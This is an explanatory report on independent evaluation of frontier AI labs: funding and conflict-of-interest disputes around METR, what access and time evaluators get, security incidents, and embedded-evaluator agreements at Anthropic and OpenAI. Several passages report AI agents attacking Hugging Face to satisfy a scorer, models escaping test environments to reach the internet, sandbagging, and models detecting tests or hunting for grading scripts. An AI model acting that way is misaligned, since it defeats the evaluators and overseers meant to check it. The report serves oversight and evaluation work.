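Commitment to the mission also helps with hiring when the labs pay more. METR said in a fundraising appeal that it has to follow the latest safety research closely, because the labs' arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they train their models. It therefore wants people who might otherwise work at a lab, and has to compete with rapidly rising salaries there. A researcher who thinks the work is unusually important may accept lower pay, but the most worried candidates are the most likely to do so, which may make a team's opinions more uniform.

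When its staff agree on which risks to test, a small organisation can become very good at a few things. Apollo has spent years on scheming and could not have built the same expertise if each researcher had chosen a different risk. Customers and governments also know what they can ask Apollo to do.

### What agreement can hide

The same concentration leaves other harms to other organisations. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for licensed evaluators focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models. They add that a company can use one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and that the screening may be the only use that needs an outside evaluation. A test of the model's general abilities wouldn't show whether the screening was fair, because that depends on the data,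 the people who use the system and what they do with its answers.

Kalkar and colleagues work at organisations that would benefit from more evaluation of this kind, including Humane Intelligence. But the gap they describe is real, and METR wouldn't deny it, since it set out to study loss of control. UK AISI covers some of what METR doesn't. It has recently studied AI-generated child sexual abuse material and the effects of voice systems on society, though the British government has removed bias from its agenda.

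A shared blind spot is harder to deal with, because it affects the risks a team does study. If everyone expects a dangerous model to pursue power over the long term, they may design tests for that and overlook a model that breaks rules to finish an ordinary task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to satisfy a scorer. METR's May report had already allowed for such ordinary motives, so it seems to have avoided this mistake. But several evaluators with similar staff could make the same error, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

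Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers set the criteria for which risks deserve regulation, and licensed evaluators would only apply them. This would reduce the influence of any group's philosophy, but someone would still have to turn a phrase like "catastrophic risk" into specific tests. Few people outside the evaluators and the labs currently know how to do that.

### The New York Post's criticism of METR

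METR's outlook became a political issue after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and he named METR. Three days later, the New York Post ran an article by Barrabi (2026), which a repost titles *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*. Barrabi argued that METR is not the fully independent group it claims to be, because it "traces its roots directly back to key figures in Effective Altruism". He also called its people globalists who believe in open borders, which has no bearing on whether their tests are sound.

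Effective altruism (EA) is a loose movement whose members use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. AFP's *Effective Altruism* traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that distance doesn't reduce our duty to help people in need. The movement focuses mainly on global poverty, factory farming and global catastrophic risks, including AI. It overlaps heavily with rationalism, an online community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Many people in the Trump administration think EA feeds exaggerated fears about AI. Amodei says he isn't part of the movement.

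METR has asked for donations on the EA movement's main online forum, and it receives money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, two groups that grew out of the movement. EA's funders also have a family connection to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), was once Amodei's roommate and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, another Anthropic co-founder. In 2022, while Karnofsky was one of its chief executives, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project.

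Barrabi also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who supported EA and invested early in Anthropic. This connects EA with Anthropic, but it isn't evidence of anything METR has done.

A day before the Post's article, the writer Kevin Bass made a more specific allegation about money in a post that drew nearly five million views. *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes his claim, which its publisher, Protos, had not verified. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, put a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Bass claims that this stake helps fund Coefficient Giving and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and that these in turn support METR. On his account, METR ultimately depends on people who gain when Anthropic does well.

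The first step is well supported. Forbes estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. The link to METR is much weaker. METR names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures among its donors, but its list is incomplete and includes pooled funds without naming their original donors, so some of the money may have reached METR indirectly. To show a bias, Bass would also need evidence that the money affected a finding.

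METR's published position is that it accepts no money from AI companies and that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority. This addresses part of the criticism, but not friendships or a shared philosophy, which were Barrabi's main subjects.

Later in the same month as the criticism of METR, Axios published *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), which described an effort by the president's allies to target Amodei. Some of METR's critics may have cared more about him than about evaluation. That is a reason to check their claims, but the family and funding ties are still real.

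### Whether the ties bias the findings

Critics of METR describe two biases. Staff who share EA's concern about catastrophe might exaggerate the danger from every lab, and those with friends or donors connected to Anthropic might be lenient towards that lab. Someone could have both, for instance by thinking that AI is extremely dangerous and that Anthropic is the safest company to build it.

METR's critical reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated AI research are some evidence that METR isn't just lenient towards Anthropic, but they don't rule out a bias towards alarm. A better test would compare METR's judgments of Anthropic with its judgments of other labs on similar evidence. But METR has had unusually deep access to Anthropic, so a harsher or milder report on another company could reflect what METR was able to see.

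The labs control who evaluates them, whatever philosophy anyone holds. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who does the reviews. A lab doesn't need to influence METR if it can choose an evaluator whose outlook it already likes. Barrabi's complaint is partly that Amodei picked his own watchdog, and that part would apply equally to an evaluator with no links to EA.

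*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, the 12 organisations behind the open letter on embedded evaluators. In the letter, they ask labs to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman objects that many members belong to one network that grew with EA money, and that the same names recur among them. Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose fund supports METR.

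Bak-Coleman regards claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as crankish, so he has less reason than most to trust people who take them seriously. But his examples are career histories that anyone can check. They show that people move among a small group of organisations, which is common in a young speciality, but not that anyone softened a finding. Because of this movement, it is risky to treat agreement among the forum's members as 12 independent judgements.

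### Conflict-of-interest rules

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in the report they affect, as the Hugging Face investigators did. It used to accept donations from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such donations made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier lab.

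Apollo, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate, because it believes evaluators should be paid fairly. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, and any separate grant or investment from an organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation can't take part in evaluating it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. This rule is clear and fairly easy to enforce, since people know what shares they own. It matters more now that Anthropic is preparing to go public, because even a small holding could soon be valuable and easy to sell.

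Relationships are harder to write rules for. An evaluator could require staff to declare a spouse or housemate who works at a lab, and keep those staff off that lab's evaluations. But the field is so small that many researchers have former colleagues at every frontier lab, and an organisation that recused all of them might have nobody left. Disclosing these weaker ties is more practical, because readers can then decide how much they matter. The disclosure needs to be in the evaluation report itself, so that readers who have never heard of the people involved will see it.

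CAISI's staff are federal employees, and US criminal law bars them from working on matters in which they, a spouse or a minor child have a financial interest. British civil servants must follow a code that requires objectivity and impartiality. These rules are older and stronger than anything a private evaluator has written for itself, but they do little about shared beliefs and don't protect staff from a minister or president who wants a different answer.

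### Moving between labs and evaluators

Evaluators hire from the labs because that is where people learn how frontier models are made. METR's founder, Apollo's mission director and some of UK AISI's senior staff came from labs. Former employees know where a lab is likely to keep its evidence and which assurances to doubt. They may still own shares in the lab, have close friends there, or have left angry, and any of these could affect their judgment.

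Staff also move from evaluation organisations to labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. A lab that hires a former evaluator gets someone who knows how outsiders test its models, and may become more careful. But evaluators who hope for a job at a lab have a reason not to make enemies there. A waiting period before staff can join a company they have assessed would weaken that incentive. It would also make evaluation organisations, which already struggle to match the labs' pay, less attractive to ambitious researchers.

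Staff also move between evaluators. The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to make it easier for experts to transfer between them. Greenblatt, now on METR's staff, was a researcher at Redwood for years. These moves don't create a financial conflict with a lab, and they spread good methods quickly, but they can also spread the same assumptions across organisations.

### Growth, products and new governments

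A team of ten can agree on its goals in conversation, but a larger one needs documents and managers. UK AISI added 23 researchers in about four months over the winter of 2023–24, and METR now has the money to expand quickly. Rapid hiring could broaden an evaluator's outlook if it brings in people from other fields, but the outlook may stay the same if new staff come mostly through referrals. METR could make this easier to judge by publishing where its recruits come from.

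Selling a product brings in people with a different idea of success. An Apollo researcher might want to spend a year on a rare form of deception, while a customer of its monitoring software, Watcher, wants fewer false alarms next month. Apollo has opened an office in San Francisco and is hiring for both research and product work. It published its conflict-of-interest rules in November 2025, before it became a for-profit company and began selling Watcher. The rules forbid separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, but a software sale is neither, so a lab could apparently buy Watcher while Apollo was testing its models.

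An election can change the goals of government staff even if their own opinions stay the same. Someone who joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 to work on safety science was working for CAISI by mid-2025, with orders to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. That person could accept the new purpose, look for old work that still fitted it, or leave. A private evaluator's board could also change its mission, but an election wouldn't force it to.

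## What can outside evaluators see before a model is released, and how long do they have?

An evaluator can test only what a lab lets it see, and METR saw very little at first. It worked on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and on Anthropic's Claude. Some people took this work for an audit, but METR said it had not audited either model. Its confidentiality agreements gave it no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally expected its findings to affect a release. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

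Access has improved since then, but unevenly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a lab can restrict: access to the model, information about it, and time. An evaluator can have ample access to the model, for example, but too little time to test it.

### What each kind of access can prove

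An evaluator with an ordinary customer account needs only one clear example to show that a released product does something dangerous. Failing to find one doesn't show that the underlying model is unable to do it, because the product's filters may have blocked the answer and usage caps may leave too few results for sound statistics. If the lab offers the same access before release, the evaluator can at least report a problem in time for the lab to fix it.

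To find out what a model knows, an evaluator needs a version without safeguards such as refusal training and filters. A poor score on dangerous biology questions is then better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The evaluator can also put the same questions to the release version to estimate how much the safeguards help. If an evaluator has only the release version and it scores poorly, the evaluator can conclude only that its own attempts to get past the safeguards failed.

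A model's written reasoning helps evaluators explain its score. A model that tries a problem and gets stuck may well lack the ability, while one that writes that it should avoid looking too capable is sandbagging. Without the reasoning, evaluators can report that a model made a false statement but have little evidence that it meant to deceive. Even with the reasoning, they can't rule out a hidden motive, because the model may not write everything down.

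Fine-tuning access lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. This can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't, so evaluators can make stronger claims about the limits of what the model can do. Without it, a finding that the model can't do something applies only to the prompts and tools they tried.

Labs can also show evaluators the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer on average once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but could read its probability from a single query.

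Evaluators with access to a model's internals can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can search these for signs that the model recognises a test, even when its text doesn't mention one. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5% and stated awareness at 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

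An evaluator with access to a model's internals can test whether its good behaviour depends on thinking that someone is watching. Without that access, the closest substitute is to edit the model's written reasoning, as Apollo and OpenAI did in their anti-scheming study, though this also requires more than standard access. Neither method is conclusive, because a signal that usually appears during a test may also represent something else.

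Training data and internal documents help an evaluator judge how the model came to behave as it does and whether the lab has described it fairly. An evaluator who knows which topics the lab removed from the training data has a better idea of which abilities to test. One who can read the lab's full test results can check the claims in its system card instead of relying on the lab's word. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's, which Charnock and colleagues treat as a minimal kind of disclosure. Full records would support a much stronger claim, though they still might not match what staff actually do.

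European rules don't yet settle which of these an evaluator should get. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires only "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code's lowest standard as the ability to send prompts and get basic information, and its highest as full access to internals and comprehensive records. The European Commission may get more access for its own evaluations. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed draft rules that would let the Commission access model weights and have every level of access a company gives its own employees.

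### How long evaluators have had

Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most model evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 before its release. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who drew on Anthropic's system cards.

In a week, an evaluator can try simple prompts, run existing benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses. It usually can't design new tests, build software to improve the model's performance, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. The lack of time matters more now than when most tests consisted of questions and answers. OpenAI points out that current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps, so an evaluator often has to build a working environment before testing them.

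*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that METR had six days at OpenAI and no direct access to data about the company's infrastructure. METR had longer at Anthropic in 2026, with three weeks to attack the monitoring system and about 11 weeks to review the August risk report, but neither project was tied to a single release.

Labs generally don't publish the access requests they refuse, so the public record shows what evaluators lacked but not what they asked for. In May 2026, Apollo Research was still asking labs for, at a minimum, the model's raw reasoning and activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with reduced safeguards, which suggests that evaluators could not count on getting them. It also asked for access to any tool a lab uses internally to make a model less aware of being tested.

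According to Brundage and colleagues, system cards seldom supply the missing details, and Google DeepMind typically doesn't even name its outside evaluators. They also judged in January 2026 that most outside assessment still relied on public access. METR had much better access for its Frontier Risk Report, published four months later, but METR is only one evaluator.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A lab could give an evaluator three days of access, or none, without clearly breaking such a promise.

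### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

A model can do damage without ever being released to the public. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instances of an internal OpenAI research model. A pre-deployment evaluation would have covered that model only if OpenAI had been preparing to release it. Labs also use their most capable models to write code and run experiments, sometimes well before release, so earlier versions of a model may have had months of access to the company's systems by the time an evaluator tests the final one.

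Testing a model also doesn't show how well the company oversees it. A monitor is useful only if it covers the agents that matter and someone acts on its alerts. Two labs could run identical models at very different levels of risk because one reviews its alerts and the other doesn't.

Published safety policies give outsiders little help in checking this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Vague wording often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The scores cover only written policies. Companies' actual practice could be better or worse, and outsiders would have to examine it directly to find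 out.

Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, is a problem even when the evaluator has the right model. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the rate rose from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the script that would grade them.

Apollo Research argues that evaluators must now assume that awareness of being tested is always present and materially affects any test that relies only on prompts and answers. The published rates don't prove this. If Mythos Preview's 6.5% rate of awareness were spread evenly across tests, and the model always behaved well when it was aware, a true misbehaviour rate of 10% would appear as about 9.4%. Awareness is a much bigger problem if it is concentrated in the scenarios that evaluators design to tempt a model,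 because those supply most of the evidence about scheming. Evaluators can't easily tell how concentrated it is without access to the model's internals, so Apollo's case for deeper access doesn't depend on its stronger claim.

One remedy is to test more often. AISI has suggested testing a model when it exceeds the previous best during training or use, when the company gives it new tools, and when outside research makes its abilities easier to bring out. A model that passed its tests as a chatbot might need testing again once it could search the web. Repeated tests would catch more of these changes, but evaluators would still need access to the company's records to judge its safeguards.

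### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have written their own minimum conditions for this work in *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues drafted for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025. The forum's founding members include METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

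SecureBio, which helped to develop AEF-1, explains under five headings how it meets the conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* adds a technical minimum that an evaluator can put any question to the model and has enough time and computing power to explore. METR and Redwood described their working conditions during an investigation at OpenAI in enough detail to compare them with the standard, although the investigation was not a pre-release test.

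| Condition | What it involves | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Open-ended queries, ideally access to internals, and enough time and computing power | Not met. The team couldn't query the main model and didn't have time to read all the transcripts |
| Conflicts of interest | No payment that depends on the result, and disclosure of other conflicts | Largely met. METR takes no money from labs, and the team disclosed its worry about future invitations |
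| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator chooses its methods and controls the interpretation | Partly met. The team drew its own conclusions, but OpenAI set the period under investigation and agreed the questions |
| Transparent methods and results | Enough detail for readers to interpret the findings | Largely met. The team described how it sampled the evidence and where its AI assistant made errors |
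| Sensitive information | The lab can't hide unfavourable results, and the evaluator discloses whether redactions affect its conclusions | Unclear. The team's worry about future invitations affected some redactions, though it stood by its conclusions |

The investigation was valuable even though it did not meet the first condition. The transcripts provided direct evidence of what the agents had done, which the team could not have obtained by querying the model again. But because the team couldn't run the model, it couldn't test its explanation of the agents' motives by repeating the situation with a different scorer or different instructions.

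AEF-1 can't make a lab give an evaluator more access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that the standard assumes the evaluator already has enough access to do the work. An evaluator without it can turn down the job or publish the limitation, as SecureBio has committed to doing. If the limitation is published, readers know how much to trust the result, but the lab may still release the model.

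### Release schedules and trade secrets

Four weeks of testing can delay a release while competitors bring out their own models, and the lab's staff have to support and supervise the evaluators. The model may also change so much in that time that the results no longer apply, as with the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

A lab can avoid much of the delay by agreeing terms in advance, appointing someone to deal with evaluators, and letting them prepare their tests on an earlier checkpoint. The evaluators could then spend the final days repeating the most important tests on the version the lab plans to release. This would be less thorough than testing the final model for four weeks, but much better than starting from scratch in the last week.

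Protecting trade secrets is a more serious difficulty. Charnock and colleagues say that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and some of its architecture. Fuller access to internals could let someone reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including its weights. Evaluators who work for several labs might also unintentionally pass useful ideas between them.

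For most of this access, the lab can keep the weights on its own servers and provide an interface that allows only approved kinds of analysis. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank whose project had Google's support, compares types of access with the security risks they create and recommends shared access tiers. Apollo Research suggests that an outsider could review sensitive details in training records and report only a conclusion. Trade secrets are therefore a good reason to control how evaluators work, but a weaker reason to refuse them access.

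Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy as well as labs, because a test loses its value if the lab learns the questions. At present, an evaluator who tests a model through the lab's interface sends the lab those questions in plain text.

In August 2026, a team led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, published a method that aims to protect both the evaluator's test questions and the developer's model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a live trial of the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had introduced as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. The trial is encouraging, but a much larger and more closely guarded model would be a harder test. Trask's team knew of no outside evaluator that had received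 a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that it could keep its test questions private.

A lab might also fear that outsiders will discover improprieties and expose it to legal or reputational damage, a concern that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions. The lab has a legitimate interest in a fair process and a chance to correct errors. But the possibility of an embarrassing discovery can't justify keeping an outside evaluator out, because it is one of the main reasons to have one.

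### Whether evaluators can keep secrets

Labs have better reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had targeted it twice that year. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the code that gives access to a lab's models, and the agent supplied it.

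Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits for public models. METR didn't notice because its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens and produce many strange error messages. METR also received no bill, since the credits were free, and it couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

In May, a group that may have wanted access to frontier models began using AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR had meanwhile exposed part of a database by mistake. It was meant to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but someone had accidentally included some sensitive outputs. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or seen any private data.

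METR had already passed an outside security review. Its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) contains an auditor's opinion on the design of its controls for one evaluation platform on a single day, 1 August 2025, so it could not have covered a server that a researcher set up privately months later. A lab that relies on such a certificate still needs to ask how the evaluator's staff work from day to day.

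The two incidents justify caution about sharing, but not a general refusal. The first attacker stole a key that worked only for public models, from a researcher who had no access to sensitive material. METR's internal barriers therefore limited the damage in March, although the database mistake shows they could fail. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones, and added spending alerts where it can. Most of this information comes from METR itself, though a security consultant checked its findings on the first attack.

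Test environments are another weak point. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found in July 2026, in which a Claude model reached the internet from within a third party's evaluation environment or while interacting with one. A lab that sends a model out for testing needs to know how well the environment is isolated. Testing in-house doesn't guarantee safety either, since OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's own test environment that same month.

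For the most sensitive material, evaluators can instead work in the lab's offices, as Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to allow. There they can inspect records on the lab's machines and leave the data in place, so the security of their own servers matters much less. A careless or dishonest evaluator could still reveal what they had learned.

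## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

An embedded evaluator can investigate things it didn't know to ask about. If it finds something odd in a log, it can open the next log, run another test or ask the engineer who built the system. But the lab still decides which systems the evaluator can access, which employees it can question and how much of the evidence it can publish. Labs and evaluators spent much of autumn 2026 negotiating those rules.

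### From small pilots to public promises

METR had already worked inside labs three times that year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* counts METR's March attack on Anthropic's monitoring as the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab's internal systems. The other two projects were at OpenAI. One was the Hugging Face investigation. The other was a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents.

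CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of that pilot. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't disclose the redactions on their own, so a reader of the summary couldn't tell whether something important was missing.

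Anthropic publicly committed to embedding evaluators on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, he called on the industry to slow the progress of AI models and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Anthropic would take that step whatever other labs did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

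The White House Accord of 29 September covered more companies but required less of them. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed it along with Anthropic and OpenAI. NPR reported that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could presumably keep that promise by hiring a firm that never entered its offices. Apart from Anthropic and OpenAI, no signatory appears to have announced an embedded arrangement by the end of November, although Google and Meta had given METR access to internal models for its Frontier Risk Report.

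### The argument over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in the Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control on 5 October.

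The labs feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have lab employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If that ban covered whole organisations and not just individuals, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. For example, the amount of computing power used to train a model is commercially sensitive, but an evaluator needs the figure to judge whether a lab's models are improving faster because AI is helping with the research or because the lab is using more computing power. If the lab removes the figure from the report, readers can't check the evaluator's conclusion.

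Both companies disputed parts of the Reuters account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators that had worked with Anthropic before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. This doesn't match the terms of the summer pilot.

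Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Such a clause could be harmless or amount to a veto over publication, depending on who decides what is confidential.

One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. On 14 October, METR proposed that labs should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. Each proposal would block a way to weaken a report without vetoing it. An employee might not mention a problem if a manager is listening, and a lab that can't block a criticism could delay it until after a release. If the evaluator can't mention redactions, readers may think an incomplete report is complete.

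### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

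Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to evaluators. Clubic reports that Anthropic is worried about architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share even this, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs it.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. For example, if METR found that a monitor had missed dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic redacted the monitor's design and its miss rate, METR could say that withholding the design was reasonable but that readers needed the miss rate.

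These terms protect readers only if the categories are as narrow in practice as Anthropic says. The heavy redactions in METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic give some reason to doubt that. METR could at least disclose the redactions, which it could not have done on its own after the summer pilot at OpenAI.

METR also accepted restrictions. The team's six members work under binding agreements, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues who can challenge the team's interpretation of the evidence.

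Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information | No approval needed. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. For now, Anthropic's approval requirement is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's rule that a lab can't remove a result for being unfavourable, unless Anthropic uses the requirement only to protect confidential information.

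Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Evaluators in the first tier lack the freedom to publish. A new evaluator might misread the evidence or handle secrets badly, which is a reason for a trial period, but a lab can deal with errors by commenting on a draft and doesn't need a veto to do so. Anthropic has also described its work with Accenture, which it pays, as at an early stage, with Accenture having more limited rights than METR. Anthropic is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

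### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It chose a different subject for each. The subjects all concern whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards would detect misbehaviour.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. According to an OpenAI post quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will set its own priorities within that run. It can query the run's checkpoints and read records of training, testing and monitoring. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment of its monitoring, after the summer pilot.

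Transluce, a research nonprofit, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to judge a model's alignment after post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour once it has learned from large amounts of text. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Transluce will look for gaps in those tests and ways OpenAI could improve them. This could reveal a weakness that affects every model OpenAI has tested with them.

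Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's staff, and will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings should still know about the offer.

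### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

Apollo has the most detailed public terms of the four. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and test the four claims from Apollo's proposal. The claims concern training, strong tests, internal use and the detection of subversive reasoning.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. Both will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess.

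OpenAI will give the embedded Apollo researchers the relevant code and training data, share the results of reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and let them query intermediate checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it could look bad.

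Similarly, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. It could therefore publish a harsh conclusion with very little of the evidence behind it.

Under the strictest rule, Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for two weeks, Apollo could report this after finding the gap in the logs. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to formally confirm the engineer's account. If it refused, Apollo could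 disclose the refusal but not what the engineer had said.

An employee can be mistaken, so some confirmation is sensible. A formal statement is also more useful to readers than an anonymous remark because it puts the company on record. OpenAI has a legal reason for caution too, since California sued it in November over dozens of alleged incidents of lost control, according to ITPro. But the rule works badly when the only evidence is an employee's memory, such as when a manager dismisses a warning in a meeting where nobody took minutes.

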